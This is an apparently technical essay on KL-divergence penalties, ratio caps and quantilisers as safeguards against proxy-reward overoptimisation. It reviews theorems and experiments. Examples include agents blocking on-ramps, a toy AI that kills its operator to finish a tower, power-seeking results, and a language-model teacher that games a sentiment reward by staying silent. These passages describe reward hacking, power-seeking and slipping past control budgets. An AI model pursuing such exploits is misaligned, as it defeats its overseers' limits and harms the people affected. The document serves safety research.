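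The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence will both keep growing, possibly along with the true value. They are more worried about a fixed KL target, because an agent can make its rare exploits more extreme with only a small increase in divergence, and can offset that increase by letting its other answers get worse.

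A reward with an upper limit rules out heavy tails. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty also stays within a ratio cap of e^(1/β), because exp(score/β) can't vary by more than that factor. The cap is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, but about 10⁴³ when β is 0.01, which gives no protection (own calculation). Limiting the reward can also cause harm. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

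### Tests of real reward models

To test whether real rewards have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The small model's scores looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

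Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats to the average divergence, yet raise the average score by less than 0.03. The theorem, by contrast, describes an enormous gain for little divergence.

These results are reassuring but limited. The search covered a negligible share of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the score rather than the tail of its error. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models the tail separately for each prompt, so tests that pool many prompts could miss a few prompts with unusually bad tails.

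Light tails are also not enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed but has no upper bound. In their counterexample, the errors depend on the true value. True values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for middling ones it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all answers with extreme scores are then middling ones with large errors, because truly excellent answers are much rarer. Selecting harder on the score eventually brings the average true value back to where it started.

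### The curves that started the debate

Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the rise and fall in quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The proxies in that experiment had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6 billion. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

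best-of-*N*: gold score = *d* · (*u* − *v* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* · (*u* − *v* · ln *d*)

The constants *u* and *v* depend on the proxy and the method. Larger proxies had a smaller *v*, so the score declined less. According to these formulas, best-of-*N* loses all its gains by the time the divergence is four times what it was when the score peaked. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is about 7.4 (own calculation). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using data up to *N* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to *N* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

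Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*N*, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A safe number of nats for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. Gao and colleagues also warn that very small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

They found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the strength of the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found something similar with newer models. It trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every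 weight.

The curves don't depend on a separate reward model, either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train directly on people's preferences, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### Penalties that grow with the ratio

One repair keeps the average but makes large ratios count for more. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1, instead of its logarithm:

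χ²(*p* ‖ *b*) = Σ *p*(*a*) · ( *p*(*a*)/*b*(*a*) − 1 ), summed over all actions *a*.

An action that has become a million times more likely contributes 13.8 to the KL average each time the agent takes it, but almost a million to the chi-squared average.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergences, a family of measures that connects all these rules. Each measure has a number called its order. As the order approaches 1, the measure becomes KL divergence. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). As the order goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, so capping the measure there is the same as capping the ratio. A limit of 1 nat lets the probability of the one-in-a-billion disaster rise to 5.9% under KL divergence, 0.004% at order 2, and 2.7 in a billion under a ratio cap (own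 calculation).

A limit on chi-squared divergence also blocks the heavy-tail construction if the errors have a finite variance. With the 1/*x*³ tail and the same limit, the average error can rise by at most 1.1 points. With a still heavier tail, such as 1/*x*^1.5, the variance is infinite and the construction works again (own calculation). Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the average reward finite for a class of heavy tails where a KL limit can fail. In their experiments, both with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences chosen to attack the reward model, higher-order penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the gold score than KL did.

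Dandapanthula and colleagues propose correcting the proxy instead. Experts label a sample of outputs, and developers use the labels to recalibrate the judge before training. Labels on ordinary outputs rarely catch rare errors, so the method samples outputs that training against a slightly different judge could have made common. Suppose, in their simple model, that 100 kinds of bad output together make up 0.1% of ordinary answers. About 1,500 labels chosen this way are enough to correct all of them with 95% confidence, whereas even 71,000 labels on ordinary answers would probably miss several (own calculation). In experiments with clinical notes and with flattering answers, recalibrating on ordinary outputs left the reward hacking in place, but the new method reduced it. The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which they acknowledge is usually impossible to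 verify.

### Measuring where the agent ends up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a chi-squared penalty that compares how much time the agent and the baseline spend in every combination of state and action, much as quantilal control does. The usual penalty compares their choices at each step, so it can stay small even when the resulting states differ greatly. In a simulation of insulin treatment, for example, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the baseline's actions, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

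They assume that the proxy has a correlation of *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that the baseline visits. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the baseline, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²) ).

For example, if *r* is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true reward is sure to improve once the proxy gains more than 0.44 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like this.

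The weak point is the correlation, because designers have to estimate it from ordinary cases. Suppose the true reward normally has a standard deviation of 1, but a one-in-a-billion disaster lowers it by a million points. Including that disaster raises the standard deviation to about 32 and lowers a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.03. A sample of 10,000 cases would almost certainly not include the disaster, so the designers would still measure 0.9 and set the penalty much too low (own calculation).

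Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments in five environments where an unrestrained agent exploits the proxy. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the agent's cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

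| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
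| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty did far better than no penalty. Measuring divergence over states instead of actions helped most for glucose, where penalties on actions didn't improve on the baseline. Switching from KL to chi-squared usually helped less than switching from actions to states, and for RLHF the difference was within the variation between runs. The RLHF column has no results for states because a chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

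Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which designers wouldn't have in practice, though the new penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths. They are harder to compute because a second neural network has to learn to tell the agent's states from the baseline's, and its estimates may be poor for rare states. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to KL divergence over states, so measuring states doesn't fix the weakness of KL divergence itself.

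### Whether developers still use the penalty

In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote that all leading language models had a KL penalty. Practice has since become more varied, mainly because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method takes its reward from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on a program, instead of from a model of people's preferences.

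*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, describes a training algorithm called GRPO that includes a KL term. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO is now the dominant algorithm for verifiable rewards, but some work from 2025 drops the KL term as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the KL penalty by subject, and its developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

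The penalty is still in use, though. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as commonly added in training with verifiable rewards, and *CatalyticMLLM* keeps it partly to prevent what it calls "exploitative outputs". *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites work for and against the penalty and keeps it in its own objective. Published recipes therefore still often include a KL penalty, but we can't assume that a given model was trained with one. Nor can we tell from these recipes what companies do in training runs they don't describe.

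Dropping the penalty is most defensible when the check is nearly perfect, such as when checking a mathematical answer that is either right or wrong. It is riskier for an agent that can pass its tests by editing them.

Some recipes keep a KL term but change what it measures. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without the term when rewards came only at the end of a task. Its experiments measured divergence from a recent snapshot of the model being trained rather than from a fixed starting model. This can steady training, but it doesn't cap the total drift, because each new snapshot becomes the next baseline. If each snapshot may diverge from the last by 1 nat, the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster could reach 5.9% after the first round and 58% after the second, and the disaster could be certain after the third (own calculation). With a fixed baseline, making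 it certain would take 20.7 nats.

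## A baseline chosen by rule or by prompt

A fixed baseline can't drift, but someone still has to choose it. Designers can specify one directly by adopting a rule, such as treating every possible plan as equally likely, or by writing a prompt that tells a language model what kind of person to imitate. A rule requires no data about how people behave, but it may make a harmful plan far more common in the baseline than any good one. With a prompt, much of the selection among plans may happen in the baseline itself, where the cap doesn't count it.

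### Short plans take up more room

Suppose a machine carries out plans written as strings of 1,000 bits, and the baseline gives every string the same probability. The machine reads each string from the beginning and ignores everything after the instructions end. A plan whose instructions take *n* bits fixes only the first *n*, so 2⁻ⁿ of all strings carry it out. That is one in 1,024 for a 10-bit plan and about one in a million for a 20-bit plan. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction*, an essay on measures of simplicity, explains that a short program takes up a large part of the space because it leaves more bits unspecified.

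In a 2021 post indexed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, the forum user itaibn0 used this fact to argue that a quantiliser amounts to a maximiser with a limit on the length of its output. The argument compares a quantiliser with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ and a maximiser that can output only *n* bits. The maximiser's best plan takes at most *n* bits, so it has a baseline share of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more, and the quantiliser does about as well. Conversely, the maximiser can use a fixed pseudorandom generator to produce a long list of sampled plans. About one in 2ⁿ of them is good enough for the quantiliser, so the first such plan should appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries, and the maximiser can give its position in about *n* bits.

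The two systems are therefore equivalent to within a constant number of bits. A quantiliser with a *q* of one in a billion is like a maximiser that can output about 30 bits. Researchers at MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's outputs and were generally dissatisfied with the idea, so itaibn0 concluded that quantilisers were a failure too.

Real plans have no marker showing where the instructions end. In the comments, itaibn0 suggests two ways the 2⁻ⁿ rule could still hold. Most of an agent's random movements might cancel out, leaving only the ones that matter. Or the agent might type the plan into another computer and then switch itself off, after which the remaining bits would have no effect.

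Designers can't remove this preference for short plans just by not rewarding brevity. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* considers a baseline that gives equal probability to every program up to some enormous length. This baseline still gives simple behaviour exponentially more probability, because so many of the long programs are different ways of writing the same simple program.

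### A shortcut of 200 bits

Suppose the honest solution to a task takes 300 bits to specify, a harmful shortcut takes 200 bits and scores slightly higher, and every other plan fails. The shortcut then makes up about one part in 10⁶⁰ of the baseline and the honest solution about one part in 10⁹⁰, so the shortcut is about 10³⁰ times as common. The 100-bit difference is about the size of a dozen characters of plain text (own calculation).

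The quantiliser would need a *q* below about 2⁻²⁸⁰ to have even a one in a million chance of picking the honest solution. But the shortcut fills the whole of the top 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the baseline, so the quantiliser picks only the shortcut once *q* is 2⁻²⁰⁰ or smaller. If the two plans scored the same, and the quantiliser split ties in proportion to the baseline, it would pick the honest solution about once in 10³⁰ draws.

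A better proxy hardly helps, as the table shows for a proxy that correctly ranks the honest solution first and the shortcut second (own calculation).

| *q* | Honest solution | Shortcut | Plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁹⁰ | about 1 in 10³³ | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 2⁻²⁰⁰ | about 1 in 10³⁰ | almost 100% | 0% |
| 2⁻²⁹⁰ | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 2⁻²⁹⁹ | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The quantiliser stays within its ratio cap in every row. But to get the honest solution, the designers would have to set *q* at about one in 10⁹⁰ and trust the proxy completely at the very top of its range, in which case they could maximise the proxy instead.

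All this assumes that the harmful plan is the shorter one. Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on KL penalties, partly support this by showing that policies with nearly the highest possible reward have short descriptions. An instruction to find whatever scores highest is short, even if the plan it leads to is long. That makes extreme scores simple to specify, but it doesn't prove that harm is simpler than honesty. That would also require "score highly" to take fewer words than "score highly without hurting anyone". This seems plausible for open-ended tasks, but some honest solutions are very short.

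### The operator and the tower

*The murderous shortcut* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, who also worked on *Catastrophic Goodhart*, presents a small model in which the harmful plan becomes the shorter one as a task gets longer. An AI must place *N* bricks in a row near a human operator. At each step it places a normal brick or a wobbly brick, each with probability 1/4, or does nothing. Safety training has left only a 10⁻²⁰ chance per step of pressing a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. Kwa then keeps only the sequences that complete the tower, much as a quantiliser would.

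In one version of the game, either kind of brick is acceptable. Killing the operator brings no lasting advantage, and it becomes likely only when the tower needs about 10²⁰ bricks. In the other version, the clumsy operator knocks the tower over if the AI places a wobbly brick while he is alive. Killing him makes wobbly bricks acceptable, which doubles the AI's chance of an acceptable action at every later step. With 75 bricks, more than 99% of the successful sequences include the murder. To keep the operator safe through a 1,000-brick tower, the chance of pressing the button that kills him would have to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ per step.

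Pressing the button uses fewer bits in total. A normal brick has a probability of 1/4, so it uses 2 bits, and 75 of them use 150. Pressing the button at the first step uses about 66 bits, but each of the other 74 steps then uses only 1, for a total of about 140 (own calculation). Kwa expects real actions that increase an agent's power to work similarly. For example, an AI that copies itself onto 1,000 servers has many more ways to succeed while the copies run.

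Kwa calls some of the model's assumptions unrealistic and lists several omissions, including human oversight, so he finds the result more interesting than directly worrying. The baseline is also unlike any competent builder. Someone who placed a normal brick 99% of the time would finish 47% of the 75-brick towers, so *q* = 0.47 would be enough for the quantiliser to succeed every time. If that builder pressed the button with the same 10⁻²⁰ chance per step, the quantiliser's chance of murder would be below one in 10¹⁷ (own calculation).

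### A reply, and a way to shorten the honest plan

Commenters on itaibn0's post made much the same reply, that a quantiliser is only as safe or as clever as its baseline. One gave the example of a humanoid robot that makes coffee. Nearly all random motor signals would leave it twitching on the floor, so quantilising over those would take an extremely small *q*. But if people can steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee about half the time, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.25, built on a model of those people, does better than they do. By itaibn0's equivalence, it resembles a human imitator that receives 2 bits of advice from a superintelligence, which leaves little room for a takeover.

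I think this reply succeeds against the claim that quantilisers are a failure in general.

It also concedes that uniform baselines are useless for practical tasks. Spreading probability evenly over outcomes doesn't make good ones common, either. If we ranked every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms from best to worst, the top 1% would still mostly be arrangements with almost nothing of value.

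Designers who have to use a rule could instead try to make the honest plan shorter. For example, they could put steel, a furnace and tools within reach of a machine that has to make one paperclip, so that a simple plan works and so do many similar ones. In the earlier example, cutting the honest solution from 300 bits to 190 would make it 1,024 times as common as the shortcut. With *q* = 2⁻¹⁹⁰, the quantiliser would then pick the honest solution 99.9% of the time, even if the shortcut still scored higher (own calculation). This approach requires the designers to already know how to do most of the job, which we can be confident about for a paperclip but not for a cure for cancer.

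### Quantilisers and power

Another simple rule gives every final outcome the same probability, however long its description. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that a quantiliser with this baseline tends to keep its options open for most of the goals it might have.

They illustrate the general idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death scores highest in two of them, so a maximiser stays alive under the other four. The next table shows how many of the six make a quantiliser more likely to survive than to die (own calculation).

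| *q* | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (always takes the best) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 (picks at random) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Raising *q* doesn't remove the tendency to survive. Even at *q* = 1, where the agent ignores its score, it survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes require it to be alive.

The theorem covers lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes, as well as certain outcomes. Let *C* be the finite set of all lotteries the agent can choose, and let *A* and *B* be two groups within it. In the game, *A* contains death and *B* contains the two kinds of fruit. The theorem requires *B* to contain *n* copies of *A*. Roughly, this means that there are *n* ways of swapping outcome labels that turn *A* into part of *B*, without disturbing the other copies or changing *C*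 as a whole. The baseline must be uniform over *C*. Write *Q*(*B* | *u*) for the probability that the quantiliser picks something from *B* when its score function is *u*. Then, for every *u* and every *q*,

number of rearrangements with *Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*A*) ≥ *n* · number with *Q*(*B*) < *Q*(*A*),

where a rearrangement assigns the values of *u* to the outcomes in a different order. If staying switched on offers 500 copies of what shutdown offers, at least 500 times as many rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown.

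The uniform distribution is over the outcomes an agent can bring about, so sampling from it is very different from choosing each movement at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination instead of turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that can reach any destination is already very capable.

The theorem also concerns the number of rearrangements of a score function, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling scores among outcomes. They might reliably choose from the minority of rearrangements that favour shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build an unaligned, power-seeking agent, and don't apply when changing the goal can't redirect decisions in this way.

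Changing the baseline can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose trusted people would accept shutdown 98% of the time and resist in one of two ways, each 1% of the time. With *q* = 0.5, the quantiliser resists at most 4% of the time under all six arrangements of the scores (own calculation). The theorem is therefore a good argument against a uniform baseline over outcomes, but it doesn't show that a quantiliser based on cooperative people would seek power.

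Philosophers dispute how much power-seeking theorems can predict. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to them and examines the 2021 model that Turner and Tadepalli generalise. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he warns that the claim may predict little, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

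### Asking for a good and capable person

Since simple rules work so badly, designers might take their baseline from human behaviour instead. A model trained to imitate people can make errors, which the next section covers, but a prompt can cause problems even if the imitation is perfect.

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) describes how to build a quantiliser from a language model trained on human writing. The prompt introduces a good person who wants to do a certain task, and the model continues with that person's plan for doing it. Sampling several plans and keeping the best gives an approximate quantiliser. Jermyn notes that the model might imitate someone who only believes they are good, which would fit the prompt just as well.

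A single plan drawn this way is about as good as a random good person's plan. Such a person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry. Jermyn therefore considers a second prompt that asks for a good and *extremely capable* person. This should raise the plans to the level of the best human work, but it also makes bad outcomes more likely. For example, the model might imitate a biologist whose very beneficial invention also makes pandemics easier to engineer.

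The added words are a form of selection. Suppose one person in 1,000 is extremely capable. Restricting the baseline to those people can make a plan up to 1,000 times likelier than in the whole population, because all the people who would write it may be in that group. Quantilising the result at *q* = 0.01 can multiply its probability by another 100. If *r* is the share of people with the trait, the combined limit for any plan *x* is

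*p*(*x*) ≤ *b*(*x*) / (*q* · *r*) = 100,000 · *b*(*x*),

where *b* is the baseline for the original population. The designers have set a ratio cap of 100, or 6.6 bits, but the system has up to 16.6 bits of selection compared with people in general (own calculation).

This limit can be reached. Suppose one plan in a million from the whole population would make a pandemic easier, and only extremely capable people can write such a plan. With the second prompt, the share rises to one in 1,000. If the proxy ranks these plans highest, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 picks one 10% of the time. A designer who applied only the cap of 100 to the share in the whole population would have expected this to happen at most once in 10,000 times (own calculation).

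The word "good" in the prompt may reduce the danger by excluding people who mean harm, but it doesn't exclude Jermyn's well-meaning biologist. Nobody can calculate the word's effect from the population figures alone.

Carey takes the idea further in a short comment, treating any prompted language model as a quantiliser whose *q* is the probability that a person would have written that prompt. This makes the guarantee almost worthless, because *q* becomes tiny. If each word of a 25-word prompt had a one in ten chance of following the words before it, *q* would be 10⁻²⁵ (own calculation). That figure is correct as a worst case, but it probably overstates the selection in practice, because many other wordings would have produced much the same plans. The rarity of the person or situation described is a more useful figure, though it is a safe limit only if the exact wording has no further influence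 on the model.

Developers may also try many prompts and keep the one that gives the best scores. Picking one plan from 1,000 drafts, each produced with a different prompt, can multiply a plan's probability by another factor of up to 1,000 (own calculation). The person who writes the prompts is then doing some of the optimisation, which a cap on the model doesn't cover.

The obvious fix is to treat the prompted model as the baseline and measure its harm directly, so that a cap of 100 really is a cap of 100. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is harmful, testers would need to check about 3,000 random plans and find none harmful (own calculation). They would also have to recognise harm in plans by people much more capable than themselves, and repeat the test whenever someone changed the prompt.

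### Tame or useful

Jermyn concludes that quantilising adds little to a language model that can already be prompted, because whatever makes the system more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Stricter selection may produce answers like those of a biologist better than any who has ever lived, or like those of a deceptive AI pretending to be a human biologist. Ten bits of selection also take about 1,000 samples for each answer, and Jermyn thinks training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computation.

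A commenter replies that a quantiliser is meant to be safer than a system that isn't based on human behaviour, when the baseline really is safe and the task needs little selection. They also suggest training a second model on the selected answers, so that the developer doesn't have to generate all the samples every time.

Another commenter proposes asking the model only for the work of a fairly good biologist, training it on its own best work, and letting the standard for "fairly good" rise over time. But each round moves the baseline. If every round keeps the better half of the model's work, ten rounds can make a plan up to 1,024 times more likely than at the start (own calculation). Jermyn agrees that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to imitating an AI, but this doesn't reassure him much, because a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous model.

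With or without a language model, a ratio cap lets the probability of good and bad plans rise by the same factor, so the more selection a task needs, the less protection is left. The table gives the *q* at which successful plans would exactly fill the top fraction, and the highest probability this *q* allows for a disaster with a baseline probability of one in a million (own calculation).

| How often the trusted source succeeds | *q* needed | Highest chance of the disaster |
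|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | certain |

A tamer baseline contains fewer unusual plans, and solutions to hard problems are usually unusual. At the extreme, a perfect prediction of one particular person would give nearly all the probability to a single action, leaving nothing to select from. Designers could widen such a baseline by predicting what the person would do if the options came in a different order or the room were slightly warmer. These changes are mostly harmless, but changing the temperature could skew a decision that depends on it, such as whether to take a coat.

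The best defence of a tame baseline is that modest gains over human performance may be enough. In the first two rows of the table, the system goes from succeeding sometimes to succeeding every time, and the disaster remains very unlikely. Much valuable work is of this kind, because competent people can do it, but not reliably. The evidence from actual quantilisers is weaker, since the ones Carey tested clearly beat plain imitation in only one of three tasks.

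*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) gives reasons to expect some improvement even without selection. People's answers to the same question vary a lot, so a model that averages them will often do better than a typical person. People also have tacit knowledge, such as recognising a correct answer without being able to state the rule behind it. A model can learn the rule from many such answers and use it to find the best case, which the people couldn't identify.

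A strict ratio cap might forbid both improvements. The average of 100 guesses may be a number nobody would have guessed, and the best case under a learned rule may be one nobody would have proposed. The designers would have to count such answers as ordinary, perhaps by grouping similar numbers together. But a grouping loose enough to admit every useful answer might also admit harmful ones.

Modest gains are also less reassuring for a research project with many stages. If mistakes at different stages can combine, the caps on the stages multiply, as they did with the daily greetings.

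## A baseline learned from people: the language-model teacher

Designers who want human behaviour as their baseline don't know the probabilities behind it, so they use records of what people did to train an imitator that predicts what a person would do next. The cap then limits the optimiser's distance from the imitator, not from the person. In a 2025 conference paper on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable optimiser can exploit the difference between the imitator and the person. They also trained a language model to play a teacher, and it learned to say nothing.

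### Close to the copy, far from the person

Suppose a bookkeeper never pays an invoice from an unknown supplier, but a model trained on her records gives such a payment a 1% chance. The model is still nearly perfect by the usual measure of imitation, the divergence of the person from the imitator, which training minimises. This divergence is an average over what the person does, so putting 1% of the probability on something she never does adds only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats.

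An agent that copies this imitator exactly pays unknown suppliers 1% of the time. Its divergence from the imitator is zero, and its divergence from the bookkeeper is infinite, because it sometimes does what she never does. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this form to prove a general point. Write π for the agent, β for the imitator and τ for the trusted person. However small ε is, it is possible that

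KL(π ‖ β) ≤ ε and KL(τ ‖ β) ≤ ε, but KL(π ‖ τ) = ∞.

An optimiser that profits from these payments will make them more often. A KL budget of 1 nat lets it pay unknown suppliers 36% of the time, and a ratio cap of 10 lets it pay them 10% of the time (own calculation). Both caps work as designed, but neither limits how far the agent can depart from what the bookkeeper would do.

More records solve the problem in this example. If she has rejected 10,000 such invoices, a sensible imitator assigns a probability of about one in 10,000 to her paying the next one. The problem is harder in situations for which no records exist.

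### A switch that the records can't exclude

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator's forecast, written ξ, is a weighted average of the forecasts of every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which then rises or falls according to how well the program predicted the records.

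The proof begins with any one of these programs and builds a twin. The twin behaves like the original until some event *E* happens. After that, it searches for a plan with an expected score above some target *v* and carries it out. *E* has to be unprecedented, such as the first invoice in a new currency. The original and the twin have then made identical predictions about every past action, so the records can't favour either of them. The twin's weight is still at least 2^−Δ times the original's, where Δ is the number of extra bits in its program:

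Δ = *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v* · ξ(*h*)) + *d*.

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, *U* is the scoring rule, *h* is the history so far, and *d* is a constant for the code that searches and switches.

Every program has such a twin, so when *E* happens the twins hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. From then on they all follow the same high-scoring policy, π. For every sequence of later actions *a*, the imitator's probability is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the policy's:

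ξ(*a*) ≥ 2^−Δ · π(*a*).

KL(π ‖ ξ) is therefore at most Δ · ln 2 nats. By the theorem, when an unprecedented event happens, some policy can reach any expected score below the maximum, with a divergence limited by the length of a short description. Cohen and colleagues divide by ln 2 instead of multiplying, so their limit is still correct but about twice as large as the proof requires (own calculation).

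The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how safe the person was. The agent can copy the imitator without using any of its budget until *E* happens, then use budget once to switch. If Δ is 30 bits, switching for certain uses at most 20.8 nats. With a budget of only 1 nat, the agent could still switch about 5.9% of the time.

A ratio cap has the same weakness, because the inequality holds for every sequence, not just on average. A cap of 2³⁰ on the whole sequence would allow the switch every time (own calculation).

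### How short the description is

The term *K*(*v* · ξ(*h*)) need not be enormous, even though it involves the probability of the entire history, because the search only needs a rough target. If the history had a probability of 2^−1,000,000, specifying the product to within 1% would take about 26 bits plus some overhead (own calculation).

The constant *d* is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues call it small because it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. Such a program is short, but even 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or 555 nats (own calculation). The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a budget of 10 or 20 nats would fail against this ideal imitator. It gives only an upper limit on the number of nats needed to switch, and the true number could be much lower.

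The theorem is also about high scores, which aren't always harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could get the maximum reward forever by taking control of whatever sets its reward. If honest work could earn almost as much, the policy in the theorem might be harmless.

Cohen and colleagues also show that total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than KL divergence. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.1, an agent can move ten percentage points of probability to its highest-scoring plan, even if the baseline would never choose it. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected score become more likely, even if the baseline is a perfect copy of the person. A finite limit on KL divergence at least excludes anything with a baseline probability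 of zero.

### Why more records help so slowly

As the records grow, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so *K*(*E*) rises and switching uses up more of the cap. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Their proof uses the event "the clock has reached step *T*", which happens only once and is simple whenever *T* is a round number. Suppose the twins wait for the next power of two. After a million steps, specifying its exponent, 20, takes about 4.3 bits. After a billion steps, the exponent is 30, which takes about 4.9 bits. A thousand times more data therefore increases the information needed to switch by about 0.6 bits, or 0.4 nats (own calculation).

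The agent may have to wait for its event. The wait for the next power of two is never longer than the time the agent has already been running, but even simpler events may be much further off, perhaps after the agent has stopped operating. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since they keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The teacher that stopped talking

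No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the imitator. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

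Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty for divergence at each token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they made the penalty strong enough to prevent this, the agent did not learn at all. They therefore built a network that limits divergence directly. It tracks the total divergence over the conversation and sets how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. Training took six million steps, and the budget rose from zero to its final level over the first three million. Three agents had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but the researchers discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward than the others.

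The agents with 20 nats learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student then usually replied with nothing, which the classifier treated as neutral and scored at 0.5. An empty exchange uses few tokens, so many fit into one conversation. The agents receive more reward from empty exchanges than from perfectly cheerful ones if each empty exchange uses less than half as many tokens (own calculation). They also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more empty exchanges.

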